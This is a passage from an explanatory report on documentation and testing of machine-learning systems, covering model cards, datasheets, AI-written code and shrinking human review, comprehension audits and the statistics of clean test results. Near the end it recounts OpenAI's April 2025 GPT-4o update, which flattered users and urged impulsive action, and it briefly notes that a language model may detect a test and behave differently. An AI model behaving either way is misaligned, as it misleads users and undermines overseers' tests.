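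The researchers then added monitoring of deployed models to the set of traceability practices, trained more flexible models on three-quarters of the responses, and tested them on the rest. In the best models, the rank correlation between predicted and reported traceability was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the teams in the same order. The researchers measured each practice's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much the prediction improves when the practice is added to each possible combination of the others. By this measure, logging predictions was the most important practice for traceability, although it ranked only 19th for adoption.

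This is plausible, but the survey can't show that logging made the systems more traceable, because its questions about logging and traceability overlap heavily. A team that records the model version and input behind every prediction already has most of what it needs to trace one, so respondents who say yes to the first question will tend to say yes to the second. Respondents who think highly of their team may also rate everything about it generously.

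Causation could also run the other way, since a team whose system is already well organised will find it easier to add logging. Shapley values cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they divide up the accuracy of a prediction and do not estimate the effect of changing a practice. A better study would give teams a sample of old predictions and measure how many they could trace correctly, and how quickly. If researchers then introduced logging in randomly chosen teams and repeated the exercise, they could attribute a difference between those teams and the others to the logging.

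### When AI writes the code

All these surveys assume that people write the code, which is no longer true at some of the companies building the most advanced models. Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares to the public that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Between July and September, the company added over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024, so its engineers would have about 45 times as much to read if they still read every line.

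AI has also taken over work that involves more judgement. The Associated Press article *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August.

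Coding agents could make some neglected practices much easier. Regression tests and documentation ranked low partly because they take effort, and an agent can produce both in minutes. But they would then be weaker evidence of how the team worked. If the same model writes the code, the tests and the reason for including a feature, the files may all be in order even though nobody at the company has thought about the feature. The recommendation to give each feature an owner only helps if the owner can answer questions about it.

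Code review used to provide some assurance that a second person had looked at a change. Developers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the main code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026) studied pull requests in open-source projects from 224 organisations working on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written code, with the nine months to June 2026.

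People kept reviewing most changes. About 80% of pull requests with no detected use of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors caused it. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, although the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

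Reviews seem to have become less thorough. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code. The decline could also have more innocent causes, such as automated reviewers now catching small mistakes first. Bodkin and colleagues treat it as a sign of reduced attention, not as proof that reviewers understand less.

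In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied who reviewed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular open-source projects. They found that 61% received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by AI and 10% only by humans. Many of these projects may review few changes of any kind, so it is fairer to compare AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects.

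| In the same projects | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Received any review | 71% | 65% |
| Had at least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Had only human reviewers | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 26% | 2% |

People helped review about the same share of AI-written and human-written changes. But on AI-written changes, they usually worked alongside an AI reviewer, and they used about a quarter of their comments to tell an agent what to do, such as fix an error. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all other human comments as review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so both groups of changes received less real scrutiny than the totals suggest.

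Careful review of AI-written code also takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A company whose output is growing quickly would therefore need to increase review time even faster to maintain the same standard.

### Whether anyone understands it

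An engineer can approve a change without understanding it, and some evidence suggests that relying on AI makes this more likely. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average did not make them much faster. Because the developers were randomly assigned to use AI or not, this is better evidence of cause than the surveys, though it concerns people learning something new rather than experts checking familiar systems.

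Staff at the leading companies describe something similar. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they had no idea what they had been doing. These are individual remarks, and open-source projects may differ a good deal from private ones. There is therefore little measurement of how well people at these companies understand their code.

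Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. For each important point, at least one of them would have to be able to answer. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the problem was fixed.

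Auditors could detect a widespread problem with a fairly small sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance that 17 randomly chosen projects all pass is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need to check 90 projects to be about as sure of finding a failure. No company has yet tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failed audit would not stop a release.

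## Does documentation change what people do?

Datasheets and model cards put in writing explanations that would otherwise be lost when the engineers who understand a system leave. The researchers who proposed them also hoped they would change behaviour. People who have to write down how they collected their data may notice a problem while they can still fix it, and people who read the documentation may choose a more suitable dataset or model and use it more carefully.

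Small experiments lend some support to both hopes, but they measured what people said, wrote or downloaded, not how the resulting systems affected people. Many published documents also leave out the information that matters most for avoiding harm, such as a model's limits.

### How to write a datasheet

In electronics, every component comes with a document that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Their datasheet has about 50 questions in seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset.

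Under "motivation", the creators explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it. Under "composition", they describe what each entry represents, how many entries there are, whether they are a sample of a larger set, and any known errors or gaps. If the data is about people, they also list the groups it identifies and the size of each. "Collection process" covers where the data came from, over what period, and whether the people in it knew about the collection and consented to it.

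The creators then record how they cleaned and labelled the data and whether they kept the raw version. Under "uses", they list what people have done with the dataset and any tasks it is unsuitable for. "Distribution" covers who can get the data and on what terms, and "maintenance" covers who will correct errors and whether older versions will stay available.

For a lender's records of past loans, the answer about sampling may be the most useful, because the records can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. An engineer who writes this down before training a model can still look for other data.

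For this reason, Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer them as the work proceeds. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. When they tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies, teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that had their own section, so they spread those questions across the other sections. On legal advice, they replaced compliance questions with factual ones that creators could answer without making a legal judgement.

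A datasheet records what a dataset's creators were willing and able to write down, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend it to prove what the dataset contains.

### A model card for the loan model

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. The card below describes an imaginary lender's refinancing model, with made-up figures.

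| Section | What it covers | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type and contact | Refinancing score 3.2, a decision-tree model from March 2026. Replaces 3.1, which used the loan default rate at the applicant's college. Contact: credit models team |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Helps underwriters decide applications to refinance student loans. Not for loans to new students or for setting interest rates |
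| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Race (estimated), sex, age and type of college |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and decision thresholds | Approval rate, and defaults within two years. A score of 620 or more means approval |
| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developers chose it | 20,000 applications from 2023, none of them in the training data. Repayment records exist only for the 12,000 that led to loans |
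| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as possible | 80,000 loans from 2018 to 2022. No refused applicants |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Approval rates: White 61%, Black 52%; men 60%, women 60%; Black women 46% |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and what the developers did about them | Type of college may stand in for race. The team has not yet tested the model without it |
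| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else users should know | Nobody knows how many refused applicants would have repaid. Retest all groups after each retraining |

Before model cards, developers mostly reported a single score for the whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But those women were White, and those Black workers were men. Similarly, the imaginary card shows no gap between men and women, although the model approves fewer than half of Black women.

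An underwriter who reads this card would know not to use the model for new students, and a manager would know to ask about the type of college before approving version 3.2. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could also use its card to seek a remedy, but a refused applicant can do so only if the lender publishes the card. They also accept that developers may keep proprietary details private and may not be able to describe the training data fully.

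A model card does not cover the rest of the lending process, such as the drop-down menu from which Earnest's employees allegedly picked reasons for refusal. System cards are meant to fill this gap. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises from data, model and product together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, though, that AI companies use both names for the reports they publish with new releases, and that many "model cards" describe parts of the surrounding system.

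### What happens when people write them

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to choose a dataset they had recently worked with and answer the full list of datasheet questions about it. The researchers interviewed them before and after.

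Most participants did not connect the questions with fairness, privacy or other possible harms until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. When asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five said no. Others mentioned only uses that company policy or regulations ruled out. One participant objected to a question about future harms because they "cannot predict the future". Many also did not explain terms that an outsider would not know, so their answers would have been of limited use to a reader.

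Some people found that the questions made them think. One began to consider how they applied to other datasets, and another liked the idea of colleagues thinking about such questions even when they had no answer.

Heger and colleagues caution that their study does not evaluate datasheets. Participants received all the questions at once, in a Word document, about data that already existed. Gebru and colleagues had recommended asking the questions during the work and fitting them into a team's existing tools. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what happens when a company sends its engineers a form about existing data than to how datasheets work when used as recommended. Sending a form this way is probably common, given how little time engineers have for documentation.

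Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested a way to show people the documentation questions earlier. Data scientists often work in a "notebook", a file that combines code, results and notes. The researchers built DocML, an add-on that displays the sections of a model card beside the notebook. It explains each section, links to good examples, connects the text to the code it describes, and warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

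Sixteen people with experience of building models took part in an experiment on DocML, and a randomly chosen half used it. All of them had already heard of model cards. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

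| | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |
| Left the notebook and card inconsistent in the first task | 2 | 6 |

The three who wrote about ethics all noted that the model used sensitive features, such as race. Datasheets and model cards were meant to prompt this kind of observation, but the numbers are tiny. If three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics regardless of the tool, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task.

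DocML made it easier to keep two copies of the text consistent, which is useful, but it did not help people find mistakes, and consistent copies can both be wrong. Bhat and colleagues compared the documents, not the models, so their results don't show whether anyone who wrote that a model used race later reconsidered using it. A 40-minute session also can't show whether people would still read the prompts after a year.

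### What happens when people read them

The most careful test of the effect of reading a datasheet is an experiment by Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. She asked 23 machine learning engineers and students to work for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted a model to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The participants had about 25 minutes to examine a sample of 171 photographs and plan whether and how to use them.

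Boyd had built two problems into the task. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% White people, so a model trained on them would probably work less well for everyone else. The people in the photographs had also not necessarily agreed to this use. She randomly chose 11 participants to also receive a datasheet that described both problems.

The participants thought aloud as they worked, and Boyd recorded whether they raised an ethical problem without being asked. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet did so, compared with four of the 12 without. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. One of them, who had dismissed much of it as irrelevant, said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" when they read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs.

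This gap is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have spoken up regardless, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias and policing were already on many people's minds.

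Afterwards, Boyd interviewed the participants with increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By then, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one. The only person who never named one had received a datasheet but had not read it. Many engineers therefore already know enough to recognize such issues, and a colleague who asks about them at the right moment might help as much as a long document. Boyd suggests occasional prompts of this kind.

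Participants who noticed a problem did not always think of a good solution. Two considered compensating for the missing dark-skinned faces by darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One of them, who had a datasheet, decided against it because facial features differ too. The datasheet may have helped more with deciding whether to use the data, since the four people who considered finding a different dataset all had datasheets. Nobody built the system, however, so the experiment shows only what participants planned to do.

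Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied readers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models for others to download. The researchers picked 42 popular models that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card of about 600 words for each model, which took 40 minutes on average. They left 92 similar models unchanged as controls.

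Downloads can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a card, so the researchers used difference-in-differences. They first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the change, so that the most popular models would not dominate the result. For each group, they then measured the change in downloads from the three weeks before the new cards went up to the three weeks after, and subtracted the control group's change from that of the group with new cards. If downloads rose by 10% with new cards and by 4% in the control group, the estimated effect would be six percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards.

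The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise among the controls. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change.

The difference between the two batches is a reason to doubt that cards reliably increase downloads, since both used the same kind of card by the same writer. The second batch had only 16 models, so a surge of interest in one or two could account for much of the rise. Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch is not very convincing. The holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and subtracting the change in the controls should allow for it anyway.

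Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely, because a download count includes both people who read the limitations and people who ignored them. A good model card should also reduce downloads by people for whom the model is unsuitable, such as a lender who reads that it was never tested on loan applications. A better study would give people a task and several models, only some of them suitable, and record which model they chose and whether they tested it on their own data first.

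### What published documents contain

Readers can't act on information that documentation leaves out. Liang and colleagues also examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
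|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about how they had made the model and much less about how well it worked or where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give overall figures for the test set, without the separate results for groups that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

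Bhat and colleagues found similar gaps when they reviewed 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. Of the 22 kinds of information they looked for, 18 were missing from more than half the documents. Only 32% of the documents described uses to avoid, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. Hugging Face labels every model's description a "model card", but these contained about as much information as ordinary GitHub descriptions that never mentioned the term.

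More recent reviews concentrate on the largest developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

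Part of the latest fall may come from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added new companies, and they gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies because those six had not submitted suitable reports. But some companies did disclose less. Meta's score halved, and AI21 Labs, which in 2024 had published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, did not do so in 2025.

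Large developers now publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues find that they often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model can do well on questions it has already seen, so a reader can't tell how far to trust a high score.

Model documentation covers safety less consistently than technical details. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that in a sample of 100 model cards, over 90% covered the technical categories, while the categories most relevant to safety often appeared in fewer than half. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, while Meta's on Llama 4 gave more space to energy use and adapting the model, so a buyer would struggle to compare the two.

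Even less information is public about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the language model inside it. Tests of the model alone leave out much of what could go wrong when an agent acts. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies made substantive comments.

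Some widely used products have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) covers 14 popular image and video generators and looks for information on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Of the generators with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to CSAM. A company may have safeguards that it does not describe, but outsiders cannot judge them.

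Nearly all these figures measure whether information is present, not whether it is true, so a developer could score well on most of them with a complete but inaccurate card. Bhat and colleagues chose simple yes-or-no questions because their reviewers could not agree reliably on how well a card described its model. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents.

### Box-ticking and automation

Critics worry that documentation becomes a box-ticking exercise, and examples are easy to find. Bhat and colleagues quote a company's model card whose ethics section said the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. It did not specify which data they meant or whether they had checked for bias from other sources. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds similar vagueness in the cards of models that anyone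 can download. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests or failures. The safety topics a card mentions depend more on the company that wrote it than on the model's popularity or technical features.

Legal duties may encourage more of this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for providers. One is whether they prepared clear and comprehensive documentation before putting the system on the market, and almost any provider would say yes. Others, such as how often the provider reviews the documentation, are harder to answer without doing the work. AllenNLP, a software library, takes a simpler precaution. Its *model_card* instructs developers to leave a field empty if they don't have the information, so readers can at least see what is missing.

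DocML's prompts got a few people to write about ethics but didn't make the model cards more accurate. Another approach is to fill in the card automatically from the software that trains and tests the model. Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* describes a tool that does this. Its example card, for a model that predicts income from census data, includes test results and the make-up of the dataset. Figures filled in automatically should match the model more closely than ones an engineer copies by hand.

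Few developers seem to have wanted the toolkit. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub about two years after its release, they found one project that used it. They suspect that the toolkit helped with the statistics, which were not the hard part, but did little for the sections on intended use and ethics.

Automated documentation has worked better where developers did not have to opt in. Of the 639 cards on Hugging Face with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that came straight from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without these tools, the section would be rare. But an emissions figure is a measurement, which software can report correctly without anyone having to think about it. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because datasheets are mainly meant to make their creators think. A sensible compromise would be to let software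 supply the measurements and have a named person write the intended uses, the limits and the reasons.

Language models can now draft those parts too. This appeals to small companies. *Simplifying software compliance* (2025) points out that they may find the AI Act's documentation expensive because few developers or lawyers understand both the technical and the legal side. Templates can help with the structure. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers free ones for data, models and applications, which teams update over a system's life.

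Sovrano, Hine and colleagues tested whether AI tools could help developers judge their documentation. They compared the tools' assessments with those of legal experts, using open-source systems of the kind the Act treats as high-risk. The assessments from DoXpert, an existing compliance tool, had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the experts'. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT had important problems. Those versions are several generations old, so current models may well do better. But the study measured only how closely the tools agreed with experts about the documents, not whether the documents were true or whether developers learned anything about their systems by producing them.

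Better drafting could make documents less informative. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models assess compliance with the AI Act, using realistic technical documentation written by a language model. The prompts give the model a short description of an AI system and a "compliance profile", which sets how well the system is supposed to comply. The model must keep the numbers plausible and consistent with each other, and must "show" the level of compliance without stating it. A company could use similar prompts to produce an impressive file for a system it had never tested, and an inspector would have to run the tests to find out.

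## How much can testing show?

Running the tests gives an inspector evidence that even good documentation can't, because the results depend on how the system behaves. But tests cover only the cases somebody chose, and people rely on the system in other cases too. Testing is good at finding faults that a team has thought to look for. A clean result sets only a loose upper limit on how often the system will fail, and that limit can be wrong if conditions change or if a language model detects the test and behaves differently.

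### What each kind of test catches

Many of the tests in today's guides appear in *The ML Test Score*, a checklist that Breck, Cai and other Google engineers published in 2017. It lists 28 tests in four groups, covering data, the model, the infrastructure around it and monitoring. The engineers drew on long experience with systems such as one that predicts ad clicks, and on interviews with the people who maintained 36 systems.

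Data checks begin with a schema, a list of rules for what each input should look like. For example, an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. Software applies the rules to the training data and to the data that arrives once the system is in use. Other data tests enforce bans on particular features and confirm that data users ask the company to delete is removed from the training data and from any model that learned from it.

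A unit test checks a small piece of code. Breck and colleagues stress testing the code that computes features, because its bugs can be almost impossible to find later. If a bug affects both the training data and the test data, the model may score well even though its inputs are wrong. Training code is harder to test because a full run is slow. Breck and colleagues suggest running a single training step on random data, which reveals many common mistakes, and checking that the model can be made to memorise its training data. An integration test runs the whole pipeline, from raw data to a working model, because a fault at one stage may not show until several stages later.

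Testing by subgroup catches faults that an overall average does not show. In one of the checklist's examples, an update improves overall accuracy by 1% while accuracy in one country drops by 50%. A common cause is that some of the training data was lost or arrived late. Breck and colleagues also suggest checking whether any input correlates strongly with a protected characteristic, such as race. That check might well have flagged the college loan default rate in Earnest's refinancing model.

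Regression tests compare a new model with the one it replaces. A release rule might require each group's error rate to stay below 5% and to rise by less than one percentage point from the last version. Teams need both limits. If each of ten releases is 0.9 points worse than the one before, they all meet the second limit, but the error rate has risen by nine points.

Staged release puts a new model into real use gradually. In a "canary" release, the model serves a small share of users first. This can reveal, for example, that it depends on new code that the company's servers don't have yet. A small live experiment can also show whether the team's test scores predict results that matter in use. Breck and colleagues suggest giving a few users a deliberately worsened model to see whether the real results worsen too, though a lender could hardly do this to its applicants.

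Monitoring continues after release because the world changes and people find new uses for a system. *We're Not Done Yet*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, gives both as reasons AI is hard to test thoroughly in advance.

| Test | Fault in a loan model it could catch | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | An income in cents instead of dollars | A false but plausible income |
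| Unit tests | Code that counts a debt twice | A correct figure that the model uses badly |
| Tests by subgroup | More wrong refusals at one type of college | The same fault in a group nobody thought to separate |
| Regression tests | A new version that is worse than the last | A fault that both versions share |
| Staged release | Servers that can't run the new model properly | Loans that default two years later |
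| Monitoring | A change in who applies | Refused applicants who would have repaid |

Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen of Google's own teams and found that no test on the list was used by more than 80% of them.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team runs n tests and the system passes them all. Call its true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others, the chance of passing a single test is 1 − p and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n.

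A system that fails a fraction p of the time can still pass all n independent tests by luck. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

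After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. A system that makes a million decisions a year could pass all of those tests and still fail about 1,000 times a year. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures that would mean in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
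| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model card that reports no failures is therefore of little use unless it also gives the number of tests, both overall and for each subgroup. If a lender runs 3,000 tests without a failure and only 100 of them involve Black women, it has ruled out a failure rate above 0.1% for applicants as a whole, but for Black women it has only ruled out a rate above 3%.

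A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the team fixes the fault by retraining the model, the test count starts again from zero.

The limit matters most for rare and serious failures. A loan model makes wrong predictions often enough that a test on a few thousand cases will measure its error rate fairly well. An agent that deletes a customer's records once in 50,000 tasks would probably pass all of 3,000 tests. Small failure rates also add up when a task has many steps. An agent that gets one action in 1,000 wrong and takes 100 actions to finish a task will make at least one mistake in almost 10% of its tasks.

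Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed how much testing the strictest reliability targets would require. For a system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

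Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this also needs too much testing. The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, so that the other versions outvote a faulty one. This works well only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can run enough tests to check that at such low failure rates.

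In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* showed how to estimate a program's future reliability from a period without failures. For someone who initially considers every failure rate equally likely, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting a second year.

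Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether good engineering practice could make up for missing tests. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support claims of extreme reliability. So a company that follows every practice in the guides still can't justify claiming a failure rate far below what its tests can show.

### When the arithmetic fails

Test cases are often less independent than they look. Suppose a team writes 30 loan applications and makes 100 variants of each by changing names and amounts, for a total of 3,000 tests. If all the variants of an application pass or fail together, the team has only 30 independent tests. Even if every test passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give.

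The rule also depends on the tests resembling the cases the system will meet. An image classifier that stays accurate when the pictures are noisy may still fail in fog, so *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to assess specific claims, each of which should name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. The paper also warns that evidence goes out of date after release, as the data, the model or the setting changes. For example, a lender that tested its model in a boom knows less about how the model will perform in a recession.

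Attackers deliberately break the assumption that inputs are a random sample. They keep trying inputs until one works, so a determined attacker may find in an afternoon a failure that would come up once in a million ordinary conversations.

Finally, a test can count only failures that the team can recognise. If a lender counts refused loans as correct decisions because it has no repayment records to check them against, adding more refusals to the test will not make the result more accurate.

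### Do better-tested systems do less harm?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from medicine, where regulators keep records of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their data, tended to have more recalls.

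This is consistent with validation catching faults before release, but the manufacturers that validated their devices may also have been more careful in other ways. Recalls were also concentrated among publicly traded companies, which may sell more devices and so have more chances to discover a fault. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that looks hard for problems may recall more devices than one that ignores them. The study gives a reason to validate devices, but it doesn't show how many recalls validation would prevent.

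For AI agents, more evidence exists about what developers test than about whether the testing helps. Hasan and colleagues studied 39 open-source toolkits for building agents and 439 applications in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks and Agentic Applications* (2025). More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, which are mostly ordinary code. Less than 5% went into the part where the language model plans what to do, and about 1% of tests covered prompts, the written instructions that steer the model. A change to a prompt could therefore alter how an agent behaves without causing any test to fail.

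Ordinary code is easier to test because its output is predictable, so developers test most thoroughly the parts they already understand best.

Measuring a system well also doesn't help the people it affects if those who act on its output don't understand the results. MITRE describes how the UK government used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test that some immigrants had to pass. Officials did not understand how high the system's error rate was, and undertrained staff checked the recordings it flagged. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. Subgroup tests or a larger sample would not have helped much unless someone had also explained the results to the officials and given them a reason to act on them.

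Practitioners mostly agree about what good testing involves. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 of them to rate 43 requirements for checking an AI system's robustness, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. But nobody has yet evaluated whether the requirements work in real audits.

### A release that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, although the company had run most of the kinds of test that the guides recommend. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released.

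OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It also changed memory and how fresh the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

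The finished model then went through four kinds of review. It generally did well on test sets for behaviour and for skills such as maths and coding. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can do harm even when the user is not malicious. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Only the expert testers who spent time talking to the model had doubts. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

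OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of rating that had helped train the model to please people. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model, but it would not have revealed what was wrong with it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

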